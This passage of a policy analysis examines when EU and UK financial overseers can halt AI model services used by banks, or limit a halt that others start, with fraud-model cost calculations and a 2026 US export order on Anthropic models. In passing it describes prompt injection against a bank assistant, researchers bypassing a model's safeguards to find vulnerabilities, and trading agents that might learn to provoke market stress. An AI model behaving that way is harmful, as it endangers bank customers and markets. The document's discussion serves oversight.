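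A direction to one of these companies could also affect banks in the EU, if it required the company to withdraw a model version that they share with British lenders. The UK regulators have agreed to cooperate with the European authorities, but they don't need the EU's consent to act.

### Use of the powers so far

There is no public record of a direction, censure or prohibition notice against any designated provider. This is unsurprising, because the regulators have overseen the first four only since July 2026 and providers have time to comply with some duties. A provider that has until July 2027 to finish its incident playbook, for example, can't yet be in breach for not having one, so there are fewer grounds for a prohibition notice in the first year.

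The regulators could already have used a direction without the public knowing. They have to publish prohibition notices, but Chapter 3C doesn't require them to publish directions. They may also have got what they wanted by mentioning the power in a meeting. There is no published case, so the two open questions, about customers outside finance and companies abroad, remain untested.

### UK and EU powers compared

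| Power | Who must respond | Trigger | Speed | Main safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU recommendation | Designated provider | A risk the Lead Overseer has identified | 30 days to comment on a draft, then up to 60 days to reply | Provider can refuse if it gives reasons |
| EU suspension order | Financial firms | A risk that remains unresolved, as a last resort | At least a month, and normally several | Authority must consider firms' continuity and give them time to leave |
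| UK direction | Designated provider | Regulator considers it necessary or expedient for its objectives | Same day if necessary | Consultation with the other two regulators, then a right of appeal |
| UK prohibition notice | Provider or financial firms | A breach by the provider | Probably months | Notice must not threaten stability or confidence |

Of these powers, only the UK direction can force a provider to repair a model. In the payslip case, a UK regulator could order the company to restore the previous version that afternoon. An EU Lead Overseer could recommend the same thing, but if the company refused, the authorities could only order the banks they supervise to stop using the service. The EU's procedure is better at making authorities consider the consequences before they act, particularly for customers outside finance, whom the Lead Overseer must try to protect from disruption.

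Both sets of powers are weaker when a bank buys the model directly from a developer that neither regime has designated. UK regulators can't direct that developer. They can still impose requirements on the banks they license, including an order to stop using the model, but only bank by bank, much as EU authorities would under Article 50 of DORA.

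## Which AI failures could justify a halt, and how wide it would be

The EU and the UK designed their oversight regimes mainly to keep technology services running, so a power to stop a service suits some AI failures much better than others. For each failure, an overseer has to ask whether the regime was meant to cover it and whether stopping the service would help.

It is unclear whether the regimes were meant to deal with a model that stays online but gives wrong answers. Under DORA, the Lead Overseer's assessment of service quality could cover it. The UK regime's purpose sounds narrower, as Breeden's April letter to MPs refers to risks from "a failure in, or disruption to" a provider's services.

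In its April 2025 analysis, the Bank of England identified four areas where AI could threaten financial stability: dependence on AI suppliers, core decisions (such as lending), trading, and cyberattacks. The four cases below describe one failure in each area.

### A model service that goes down

Both regimes cover outages more clearly than any other AI failure. As an example, the Bank described a future in which banks rely heavily on outside suppliers' AI models to serve customers. If one or several key models failed, many firms might be unable to make time-critical payments. The Bank compared this with July 2024, when a flawed update from the security company CrowdStrike interrupted many services, including banking and payments.

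A halt is no use in an outage because the service has already stopped, and overseers would want the provider to restore it. A halt could help if a fault is still spreading. An early order to stop sending out the CrowdStrike update would have protected computers that had not yet installed it, but a supplier whose customers' machines are crashing would probably stop without an order.

Overseers can learn from outages how much disruption a halt would cause, because a bank's customers are affected in the same way whether a model breaks or a regulator switches it off. UK firms must set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the most disruption they could accept before it causes intolerable harm. According to the FCA's 2024 *AI Update*, these rules cover any AI that supports such a service. The Financial Policy Committee has also set a tolerance for critical payments. A regulator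 that halted a payments model for long enough to exceed these limits would cause the kind of harm the rules exist to prevent.

### A shared model that makes the same credit error

A faulty credit model can cause harm without any outage. In the Bank's 2025 example, many lenders rely on the same open-source model components or data, which contain an unnoticed error. They all misjudge the same risks and misprice loans. When the loans go bad, several large banks make losses at once, and they lend less or lose the public's confidence. The Bank pointed to the 2008 financial crisis, when lenders and investors also mispriced risk collectively. A bank can't rely on comparisons with its competitors to catch this kind of error, because they would be making it too.

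While the UK regime's rules were still a proposal, the FCA wrote that the concept of a provider's services was "broad enough to encompass considerations around the systemic use of a common AI model", and gave data bias and model robustness as examples. The regulators' later guidance on "model drift" also supports the interpretation that the regime covers such a fault.

This is good evidence that UK regulators think they can question a provider about a flawed model, demand test results and set standards. It is weaker evidence that they would order a halt, because the FCA was discussing the scope of the regime and did not mention switching anything off. A court could disagree with the FCA about what the statute covers.

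A wide halt to a lending model would be hard to justify. Lending losses build up over months and years, so regulators usually have time to investigate before acting. Stopping the model would not fix loans that banks have already made. If lenders had no other way to assess applicants, a halt would also cause the credit shortage the Bank is worried about.

Applicants whom the model wrongly rejects are harmed sooner. A bank could help them by suspending automatic refusals and having staff decide those cases, while the model continued to approve applicants with high confidence. If the model was approving too many risky loans, the bank would suspend automatic approvals instead. In either case, the bank can stop the model from making one kind of decision without involving the provider.

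The Bank's own example also has no provider that overseers could order, under either regime, to switch off the faulty code, because anyone can download open-source components and each lender runs its own copy. Overseers would have to act through the lenders, using ordinary supervision and the PRA's 2023 principles on managing model risk, which Breeden told MPs deliberately include factors relevant to AI.

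A credit error on this scale was still some way off in 2025. The Bank judged then that the use of AI in credit risk management was at an early stage overall, although some lenders used it to screen, score and price loans. Insurers already used AI widely in pricing and underwriting, so a shared pricing error could plausibly appear in insurance first.

### Trading agents that act alike

An AI trading agent can do what its owner wants and still contribute to a crash. If many firms' agents use similar models or data, they may buy the same assets and then all try to sell them on the same day. Falling prices would force firms trading with borrowed money to sell more. The Bank also raised the possibility that agents could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. In November 2026, the Financial Policy Committee warned that increasingly autonomous AI could amplify volatility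 and pressure on liquidity, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

The risk that AI traders will make similar decisions is mostly a concern about the future. In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Experiments with language models as investors have had mixed results. In some, the models relied on their own information and followed the crowd less than people do, but researchers could also make them herd by telling them to maximise profit. The Bank of England, the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, are now running their own simulations. According to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), they will compare AI portfolio managers with rules-based ones to find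 out what makes them more or less likely to make similar decisions.

Of the four cases, this one fits the regimes worst, because the supplier's service has neither failed nor been disrupted. A UK regulator might still have the legal power to halt it, since a direction only has to be necessary or expedient for the regulator's objectives. But halting the supplier's service would probably not affect many of the traders involved. The Bank found in 2025 that specialist trading firms and systematic hedge funds, which trade by quantitative rules, tended to build their models in-house.

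A halt could also make a crash worse. Suppose a third of the traders in a falling market use agents that run on one developer's model, and a regulator has the model switched off. Some of those agents may have been about to buy. The traders would suddenly have to manage their positions by hand, and some would sell everything to be safe.

Exchanges have a better tool in the circuit breaker, which pauses trading after a sharp price move. It stops everyone in that market at the same time, whichever model they use, so nobody has to work out which agents are to blame. Breeden said work on AI trading could explore whether markets need something like "circuit breakers or kill switches" for faulty AI models. In its July 2026 report, the Bank of England also asked whether regulators have the visibility, indicators and means of intervention to contain what many agents do together. Halting a supplier's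 model might make sense if one product was clearly driving the selling and the firms using it couldn't stop it themselves.

### A useful model with dangerous cyber abilities

Banks may be happy with a model that criminals could use to attack them. In her June speech, Breeden called the advance in AI's cyber abilities her most immediate concern for financial stability. The Bank's July report cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a problem that takes a human expert about 12 hours. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, by the International Monetary Fund economists Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), argues that the main danger is how quickly, often and widely AI can find weaknesses, more than any new type of attack.

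In May 2026, the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA jointly warned that the cyber abilities of the most advanced models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" (Muvija M and Abdulla, 2026, *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models*). They told firms to plan for these risks and reduce them. Their recommended steps, summarised in the Bank's July report, cover management, software weaknesses, suppliers, protection and recovery, but do not include giving up the models.

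Cutting off only financial firms would be counterproductive, because criminals would keep whatever access they had while banks would lose a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems. As an example of what the new models can do for defenders, the same report says that Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Even in the Bank's most favourable scenario, firms could come to depend on a handful of AI companies for their cyber defence, so a halt would leave many firms exposed at once.

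Withdrawing the model from everyone would deny it to attackers, but they could probably get a comparable one before long. The July report cites evidence that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The Bank of England therefore expects limits on access to give defenders time but not to prevent misuse indefinitely. Its November report says that open-weight models have continued to improve. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) intends the policy options in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) to apply to any current frontier model, and halting a single product would leave the others available.

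A few months' delay might still be worthwhile. But whoever ordered it would have to weigh national security and the effects on every industry that uses the model, and financial overseers are badly placed to judge either.

They are much better placed when the weakness lies in how banks use the model. The Bank warned in 2025 that if large firms deployed the same model with the same security flaw, the whole system would be vulnerable. One such flaw is prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates a model through the text it reads. If criminals discovered a message that made a widely used customer assistant reveal account details at any bank, banks should cut off the assistant's access to customer records within the hour, and a regulator would have good reason to insist on it. The assistant could still answer general questions about opening hours and mortgage rates.

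### Four widths of halt

The same faulty model can often be stopped in several places. The table compares four of them, from narrowest to widest.

| Width | What stops | What keeps running | Failure it might suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One bank's function | One use of the model, such as automatic loan refusals | The bank's other uses, and all other customers | A credit error or an insecure assistant |
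| One model version for financial users | That version at every bank, insurer and payment company | Other versions and models, and customers outside finance | A bad update |
| A cloud's whole AI platform | Every model that the cloud company sells, whoever developed it | The cloud's storage and ordinary computing | Intruders in the platform itself |
| A cloud region | Everything that runs in one group of data centres | The same services in other regions | Intruders or physical danger at the site |

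A bank can stop one function without an order, although its supervisor could give one. It can do so within minutes if it has built a way to, and can restart the function just as quickly. If the same fault affects a hundred banks, stopping it this way takes a hundred decisions, and some banks will be slower than others. But each decision can reflect how that bank uses the model, and supervisors can start with the banks where the fault is doing the most damage.

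Withdrawing one version from financial firms requires the provider's help, and the provider has to know which of its customers are financial firms. If a bank uses the model through another company's fraud software, the provider's records may list only the software company. Returning to the previous version can also cause new errors. Fraud models typically give each payment a score, and the bank blocks payments above a cut-off. If the old version gives generally lower scores and the bank has adjusted its cut-off to suit the new one, going back would let more fraud through until the bank changed the cut-off again. Hospitals and shops could keep using the new version, but financial firms for which it was working would lose it too.

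Closing the whole AI platform would also stop the models that banks might switch to. A bank with a back-up from a different developer, bought through the same cloud, would lose both models at once. It would be better off if the provider removed only the faulty model. A platform-wide halt is easier to defend if attackers have broken into the platform and could tamper with any model on it, because the back-up would then be unsafe too.

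Shutting down a cloud region is a poor way to stop an AI model. A provider can host the same model in several regions, so it might keep running elsewhere while banks lost access to account records and payment systems that have nothing to do with AI. Amazon's outage in October 2025 showed how far the effects of losing one region can spread. None of the four failures above would justify shutting down a region.

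UK regulators could in principle direct a designated provider to carry out any of the three wider halts, while EU authorities could only order financial firms to stop using the service. The UK's legal power is therefore much broader than the range of failures that would justify using it.

### Weighing a halt of a fraud-screening model

A faulty fraud-screening system is a harder case than a faulty credit model, because leaving the fault in place and halting the system both cost money every day.

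Several banks use the same model to screen 10 million payments a day. After a faulty update, the model misses 500 frauds a day that it used to catch. Each is worth 2,000 pounds, so the fault costs 1 million pounds a day. The provider can't restore the previous version and expects a fix to take three days.

If the banks stop using the model, they fall back on simple rules, such as holding any large payment to a new recipient. In this example, the rules catch all 500 of the extra frauds and let no other frauds through. But they also hold 200,000 payments a day for staff to review. The staff can clear only 50,000 a day, so the backlog grows by 150,000 a day.

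To compare the two harms, count one payment that waits for one day as a payment-day of delay:

- backlog at the end of day one: 150,000 payments
- backlog at the end of day two: 300,000 payments
- backlog at the end of day three: 450,000 payments
- total delay: 150,000 + 300,000 + 450,000 = 900,000 payment-days
- fraud prevented: 3 × 1 million = 3 million pounds.

The halt is worthwhile only if a day's delay costs less than about 3.33 pounds per payment on average (3 million pounds divided by 900,000 payments).

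Whether a halt is justified also depends on how long it lasts. The total fraud it prevents grows by the same amount each day, but the total delay grows by more each day, because new work adds to the existing backlog.

| Length of halt | Fraud prevented | Total delay | Break-even cost of a day's delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | £1 million | 150,000 payment-days | £6.67 per payment |
| 3 days | £3 million | 900,000 payment-days | £3.33 per payment |
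| 7 days | £7 million | 4.2 million payment-days | £1.67 per payment |
| 14 days | £14 million | 15.75 million payment-days | £0.89 per payment |

If a day's delay costs 2 pounds per payment, the halt costs 300,000 pounds on the first day, 600,000 on the second and 900,000 on the third. On each of those days it costs less than the fraud it prevents. On the fourth day it would cost 1.2 million pounds, more than the fraud it would prevent, and the banks would do better to turn the faulty model back on. An overseer might therefore be right to order the halt on Monday but wrong to keep it in place on Thursday, even though the fault had not changed.

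These figures assume the repaired model can screen the whole backlog as soon as it returns. If staff have to clear the 450,000 waiting payments by hand at 50,000 a day, this takes another nine days and adds 1.8 million payment-days of delay. The break-even cost then falls from 3.33 pounds to 1.11 pounds, so a halt may no longer be sensible.

The legal grounds for a halt are also less obvious than they look from the sums involved. Losing 3 million pounds to fraud harms the victims but is tiny for the UK financial system. The FCA could cite consumer protection, but the Bank, which has to act for financial stability, would find it hard to justify an order. The 450,000 payments stuck in a queue might worry the Bank more than the fraud.

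### Why the deciding facts lie with the banks

The provider in this example knows how many payments it screens, what went wrong with the model, and roughly when the model will be fixed. Almost every other number in the calculation comes from the banks.

Even estimating the cost of the fault would require information from the banks. The provider sees the scores its model gives, but a bank often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains, perhaps days later. On the first morning, the figure of 500 extra frauds would be a guess, and the banks would be the first to improve it.

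The banks also know how many payments their fallback rules would hold and how many staff can review them, and these numbers greatly affect whether a halt is worthwhile. If the rules held 60,000 payments a day instead of 200,000, the backlog would grow by only 10,000 a day. A three-day halt would then cause 60,000 payment-days of delay, and it would be worthwhile unless a day's delay cost more than 50 pounds per payment.

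Only the banks and their customers can say what a delay costs. Most people would barely notice if a birthday gift of money arrived a day late, but a late payment can make a house purchase fall through. Suppose one held payment in every thousand is for a house purchase like this, and each day's delay costs the customer 3,000 pounds. Those payments alone bring the average cost to 3 pounds per held payment per day, close to the 3.33 pounds at which the halt is no longer worthwhile.

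Totals can also hide large differences between banks. Imagine that only two banks use the model and each accounts for half of the payments and half of the fraud. Their fallbacks look like this:

| | First bank | Second bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payments held per day | 20,000 | 180,000 |
| Payments cleared per day | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Daily growth in backlog | 0 | 150,000 |
| Fraud prevented in 3 days | £1.5 million | £1.5 million |
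| Break-even cost of a day's delay | None, as staff clear held payments the same day | £1.67 per payment |

Together they produce the totals in the original example. The first bank should stop using the model immediately, whatever a day's delay costs. The second should do so only if a day's delay costs less than £1.67 per payment. A single order to the provider would treat both banks alike and could easily be wrong for one of them.

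A bank, unlike a provider, can also keep the faulty model and add its own rule. Suppose most of the missed frauds are payments to accounts opened in the past month. Banks that knew this might hold only those payments, which could number 40,000 a day across all the banks and include 400 of the 500 extra frauds. Staff could review them all the same day, so no backlog would build up. This would prevent 800,000 pounds of fraud a day and would be better than a full halt unless delays cost almost nothing.

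In the UK, the PRA and the FCA are well placed to collect these facts because they supervise banks as well as overseeing designated providers. In the EU, the Lead Overseer deals with the provider and competent authorities deal with the banks, so the information is initially split between them. In either system, supervisors could ask banks in advance how many payments their fallback would hold, how many their staff could clear and which ones can't wait. Otherwise they would have to ask on the day of the fault, when the staff who know the answers would be busiest.

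## Can overseers prevent or limit a halt that someone else starts?

A financial regulator will sometimes want an AI service to keep running after someone else, such as a foreign government or the provider itself, has decided to stop it. The regulator then needs to prevent the halt, delay it, or reduce the number of firms that lose the service. EU and UK overseers can do very little to restrain a foreign government and not much more to restrain a model developer, so most of the protection has to come from banks' own preparations.

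### Why restraint is harder than ordering a halt

An authority can stop banks using a model by ordering the provider to switch it off or the banks to give it up. Only an order to the provider can prevent or limit a halt that someone else starts. DORA's suspension orders are addressed to banks, so they cannot bring back a model that its supplier has withdrawn.

Keeping a service running also takes more cooperation than halting it. A company ordered to halt only has to switch the service off, but one ordered to continue has to keep supplying computing power and fixing faults, and it may need permission from the model's owner.

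An order to continue is also more likely than an order to stop to clash with another country's law. If a British regulator tells a company to stop serving British banks, the company can usually obey without breaking American law. But if the US government has already told the company to stop and the British regulator tells it to carry on, the company has to disobey one of them.

### The order of 12 June 2026

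Anthropic, an American model developer, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known US use of export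 controls of this kind. The order took effect immediately, at 10:21 pm in London and 11:21 pm in Frankfurt.

The order left American citizens free to use both models, but Anthropic cut off every user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company did this because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card don't prove citizenship, and a single corporate account might serve hundreds of staff from many countries. With a week's notice, the company might have been able to ask its business customers to certify who was using the models. Its older models stayed available throughout.

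Better checks would have helped American customers much more than European ones. Nearly all staff at French and British banks are foreign nationals under US law, so even a perfectly targeted version of this order would have cut those banks off.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said that weaker models, including competitors', could do the same, and that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company had an interest in playing the finding down, and the government did not set out its evidence in the letter, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the order was proportionate.

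Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold Fable 5 through their clouds, and their customers lost access too. All three had been on the EU's list of designated providers since November 2025, but this made no difference because the developer had withdrawn the model from everyone. Amazon's Lead Overseer could probably have demanded the researchers' report, since Amazon was selling the model to European customers. The report would have helped the overseer understand the dispute but wouldn't have restored the service.

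On 26 June the US government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Customers who bought directly from Anthropic got the model back first and the three clouds followed soon afterwards, so banks that had bought through a company that European authorities oversee waited slightly longer.

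Fable 5 also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to an older model. A bank that was using Fable 5 to check its software would have needed to retest the model, so the disruption to the bank could outlast the halt.

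### What banks lost, and how regulators responded

The order probably did little direct damage to finance. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, hardly long enough for a careful bank to rely on it for anything important. Anthropic reported no disruption at a bank in either of its statements.

Most British banks had never had access to Mythos. Two weeks before the order, Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026) quoted the Bank of England's governor as saying that Anthropic was willing to share the model on a trial basis but that this had been "somewhat caught up" in the process with the US administration. Harriet Rees, Starling Bank's chief information officer and one of the Treasury's "AI champions", told Seers in July, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, that only a very small number of banks in Britain had access, mainly the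 UK operations of American lenders.

These banks had expected to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems before criminals did, and they lost that defence. A bank that finds a weakness six weeks late may not know for years whether the delay mattered. The events of June 2026 are good evidence of how suddenly a foreign government can cut off a model, but they don't show what would happen if banks lost a model they already used for payments or lending.

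No public record shows an EU or UK financial regulator using a formal power in response to the loss of access. *UK financial regulators' tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock* (Figueiredo, 2026), published the day access returned, reported that UK regulators had sharpened their public warnings about AI. In his annual Mansion House speech in July, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey again asked the United States for a more cooperative approach to the risks of the most advanced models.

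In July, the European Central Bank gave banks, including the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, until 31 October to meet its demands on AI-related cyber risk (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*). By October, regulators in Europe and the United States were questioning banks about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks*). Most of this scrutiny concerns attacks, but a bank with excellent defences against hackers could still have no substitute for a model that its supplier withdraws overnight.

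### What the EU and UK powers could have done

In the EU, a Lead Overseer could have recommended that Amazon, Google or Microsoft keep the model available to European banks. Each company could have replied that the developer had withdrawn it and that US law barred access, and those reasons would be hard to fault. The halt also lasted 19 days, less than the 30 days a provider has to comment on a draft recommendation.

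The UK had not designated any providers by June, so its regulators had no company to direct. If the same order arrived today, they could direct Google's Irish cloud company that same night to keep supplying Fable 5. This would achieve nothing, because Anthropic controls the model.

The conflict of laws is clearest when the designated company belongs to the group that makes the model. Suppose the US government barred foreigners from one of Google's models and a UK regulator directed Google's Irish company to keep supplying it to British banks. The American parent would risk criminal penalties under US export law if it helped, and the UK's immunity from damages claims would not protect it from them. Disobeying the UK direction would risk censure and a British court order. The company would almost certainly obey the US order, so the direction would mainly show the limits of the regulator's power.

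The EU already has a law for this kind of conflict. Its 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, chiefly US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Lawmakers could extend it to export controls on AI models, but that would only raise the European penalty for complying with those controls. The company would still face two incompatible orders, and European banks would still lack the model if its American owner decided it would lose less by dropping them than by defying the US order.

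Overseers have more to gain by asking for things that the foreign order does not forbid. In June, it was still legal to supply Anthropic's older models. A UK regulator could require a designated cloud company to keep an earlier version ready for financial firms, with enough computing capacity reserved for all of them to switch to it at once. It could also require the company to tell regulators as soon as it learns of a halt, unless the foreign order demands secrecy. Lead Overseers could recommend similar arrangements in the EU, and a provider would have few good reasons to refuse. These arrangements have to be in place before a halt, because a regulator's direction can't produce spare servers overnight.

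### Amsterdam Trade Bank

Foreign orders had already badly damaged one Dutch bank through its suppliers. Amsterdam Trade Bank, a subsidiary of the large Russian bank Alfa Bank, had held a Dutch banking licence since 1994 and had more than 23,000 private customers. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the UK sanctioned Alfa Bank on 24 March 2022, and the United States sanctioned both banks on 6 April. Each country gave customers and suppliers 30 days to wind down their dealings.

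The Dutch central bank (DNB) explained what followed in a letter to the finance minister, *Feitenoverzicht inzake faillissement Amsterdam Trade Bank N.V* (2022). Amsterdam Trade Bank decided to close in an orderly way, but it relied largely on British and American systems and services to do so. Several suppliers and some staff left or threatened to leave. The bank saw no prospect of quickly replacing any of these suppliers with one able and willing to take over. DNB was in daily contact with the bank but could not solve the problem. On 22 April a court declared the bank bankrupt at the bank's own request.

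Microsoft had switched off the bank's systems eight days earlier, according to *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie*, a case note by the Dutch law firm VBK. That was about three weeks before the American deadline. The court-appointed trustees argued that American law allowed Microsoft to wait the full month, the trade magazine Computable reported.

The trustees' report, which the trade finance magazine GTR used for *Solvent but bankrupt*, also describes problems unrelated to the cloud. Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS had blocked the bank's accounts, other banks were refusing its payments, an unnamed supplier had withdrawn its connection to Europe's shared payment system, and a last attempt to sell the bank had failed the evening before the bankruptcy. Computable's account, in which the bank failed because Microsoft and Amazon closed their clouds, is too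 simple, because the sanctions would have crippled the bank even if it had kept its email.

After the bankruptcy, the trustees needed the bank's records, which were on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft refused access because it feared breaking sanctions, and wanted the trustees to get an exemption from the American and European authorities first. On 3 May an Amsterdam judge ordered Microsoft to open the records within 48 hours, with penalties of 10 million euros a day, up to 100 million. The legal scholar Wessels (2023) explains in *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies* that the judge thought an exemption would take months and that Microsoft was unlikely to be breaking sanctions by giving access. The judge addressed the order to Microsoft Ireland Operations, which the UK Treasury designated in July 2026.

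VBK suggests that Microsoft may have waited for a court order so that it could justify its actions to the sanctions authorities. This is speculation, but it implies that a UK direction could work when a foreign law is unclear and the provider is being overcautious. An order from a local authority can then give the provider a defence for doing what it may already be allowed to do. The June 2026 order left no such uncertainty, because it immediately barred all foreign nationals from both models.

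Amazon agreed, without a court order, to release the bank's data through a foundation that the trustees had set up. *Payout Dutch Deposit Guarantee Amsterdam Trade Bank, 2022* (DNB, 2024) reports that DNB paid out 95% of the guaranteed deposits within a month, so depositors were also well protected. A small bank can fail this way without much harm to the public, but deposit insurance would be much less effective if several large banks lost the same supplier at once.

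### Exit plans, transition periods and second suppliers

DORA now requires exit plans and transition periods for critical functions, which are meant for a bank that has to leave its suppliers, but it came too late for Amsterdam Trade Bank. DORA also requires contracts to provide for the return of the firm's data in a usable form when a service ends. In the UK, a designated provider must plan for the orderly end of each systemic service, and firms must plan their own exits.

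A clause promising a transition period works well against a provider that wants to drop an unprofitable product. It may also help when the law leaves some time, as the 30-day sanctions period did, because the bank can insist that the supplier use all of it. The clause gives almost no protection against an immediate ban, because a supplier usually can't keep a promise that the law forbids.

The value of each preparation depends on how much notice the bank gets:

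| Preparation | No notice, as in June 2026 | 30 days, as in the 2022 sanctions | A year, as when a provider retires an old product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exit plan with no substitute ready | Tells staff which work to do by hand first | Enough for simple tasks | Usually enough |
| Transition period in the contract | Almost no help | Stops the supplier from leaving early | Gives the bank time to move |
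| Second supplier already connected and tested | Works if the order doesn't cover that supplier too | Works on the same condition | Works |
| Open-weight model on the bank's own machines | Works, perhaps less well | Works, perhaps less well | Works, perhaps less well |

The condition on the second supplier matters because one order could halt both suppliers. The June order covered two models from one company, so a bank could have switched to another American developer the same evening. That would not have been possible if the order had covered every advanced American model. A back-up bought through the same cloud could also be lost along with the main service.

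Banks tend to spend too little on back-ups because they don't bear the whole cost of a halt. Suppose a tested second model costs a bank £200,000 a year, and a 19-day halt would cost it £100,000 a day, or £1.9 million in total. The back-up pays for itself only if the annual chance of such a halt is above about 10.5% (£200,000 divided by £1.9 million). If the halt also costs the bank's customers and other banks £200,000 a day, the total harm is £5.7 million, and the back-up is worth having at any chance above about 3.5%. At a 5% risk, the back-up would be worth having overall, but the bank would save money on average by going without it. This is a good reason for supervisors to require back-ups for important functions.

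### What diplomacy can achieve

Regulators and ministers tried persuasion before and after the June order. In May, Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities that Bailey chairs, about the threats Mythos could pose to banks. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported that this followed concerns that EU banks would learn nothing about the model. A briefing lets regulators warn banks about what attackers may soon be able to do, but it doesn't let the banks use the model to defend themselves.

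After the order, the British government spent the weekend asking the White House to exempt the UK. A source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). The European Commission's spokesperson said publicly that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Access returned after Anthropic had changed the model's safeguards and reached an understanding with the US government. There is no sign that foreign requests sped this up, though private conversations could have helped.

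Financial regulators might do better to negotiate the terms of future orders in advance. When authorities sanction a company, they often issue licences that let people finish their dealings with it. Amsterdam Trade Bank's trustees worked under British and American licences of this kind. An export order on an AI model could similarly let regulated banks keep using it for 30 days while they moved to something else.

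American officials would want safeguards in return, and banks can offer more than most users. Banks have known legal identities and check their staff, and their supervisors can inspect them. They could agree to use the model only for named tasks and to block cybersecurity requests during the 30 days. The US government approved Mythos 5 for selected American organisations on 26 June, which showed that it was willing to grant access to one organisation at a time. It is unclear whether it would do the same for foreign banks, especially if it worried that foreign staff might misuse the model.

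American bank regulators might be useful allies. The banks they supervise employ foreign nationals and have large operations in London and Frankfurt, so a sudden ban would disrupt those banks too.

### When a provider stops its own model

A developer may also withdraw a model because it has discovered a danger. Developers can limit access in less visible ways too. They can restrict a model to selected customers, as Anthropic did when it released Mythos in April to a small group that included JPMorgan, or tighten its filters, as Anthropic did when it restored Fable 5. No overseer can force a company to sell a product to banks that have never had it, so the harder question is whether an overseer should be able to delay the withdrawal of a model that banks already use.

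After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Its proposal would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

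Anthropic says that in the most severe cases, such as attackers using a jailbreak to cause devastating damage to banking systems, it would start deploying countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

All four criteria measure the danger of leaving the model as it is, not the harm to customers who lose it. That makes sense for a scale meant to rank jailbreaks, but a company deciding whether to switch off a model also needs to weigh that harm, which banks and their supervisors are better placed to assess.

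Suppose a developer discovers that criminals could use its model to break into companies. It estimates a 1% chance each hour of an attack that would cause 50 million pounds of damage, so each hour of waiting has an expected cost of 500,000 pounds. Stopping the model without warning would cost banks 300,000 pounds an hour until their fallbacks were ready, so the developer should stop immediately. If the chance were 0.2% an hour, waiting would cost only 100,000 pounds an hour, and it would be better to give banks time to prepare. The time they need hardly affects the answer, because a longer delay increases both total costs in about the same proportion. The decision depends on which hourly cost is higher, and the developer and the banks each know only one of them.

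This is a reasonable argument for letting an overseer ask for a delay, since the developer has little reason to count the banks' costs in full. But an overseer with the power to insist on a delay could also judge wrongly, because it would know the cost to banks far better than the danger to hospitals, power companies or anyone else the criminals might attack. If the attack happened during the delay, the overseer would have forced the developer to keep running a dangerous product it had tried to withdraw. Developers might also respond by halting first and telling regulators later, or by refusing to sell to banks.

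UK regulators could already try to delay a halt by issuing a direction to a designated provider. DORA has no binding equivalent, and its mandatory transition period suits the end of a contract better than an emergency suspension that the provider calls temporary.

A duty to give notice would bring most of the benefit with less risk. The provider would tell regulators as soon as it was seriously considering a halt, and say which version and functions it meant to stop. Supervisors could then help it find the banks that most needed a few more hours. Any delay that regulators can impose should be short, perhaps a day at most, and limited to critical functions such as payments. The provider should be able to refuse if it believes that people outside finance are in serious danger. This leaves the final decision with a company that may be wrong, but the company is usually better placed than a financial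 regulator to judge a danger that is spreading quickly.

### Relying less on American suppliers

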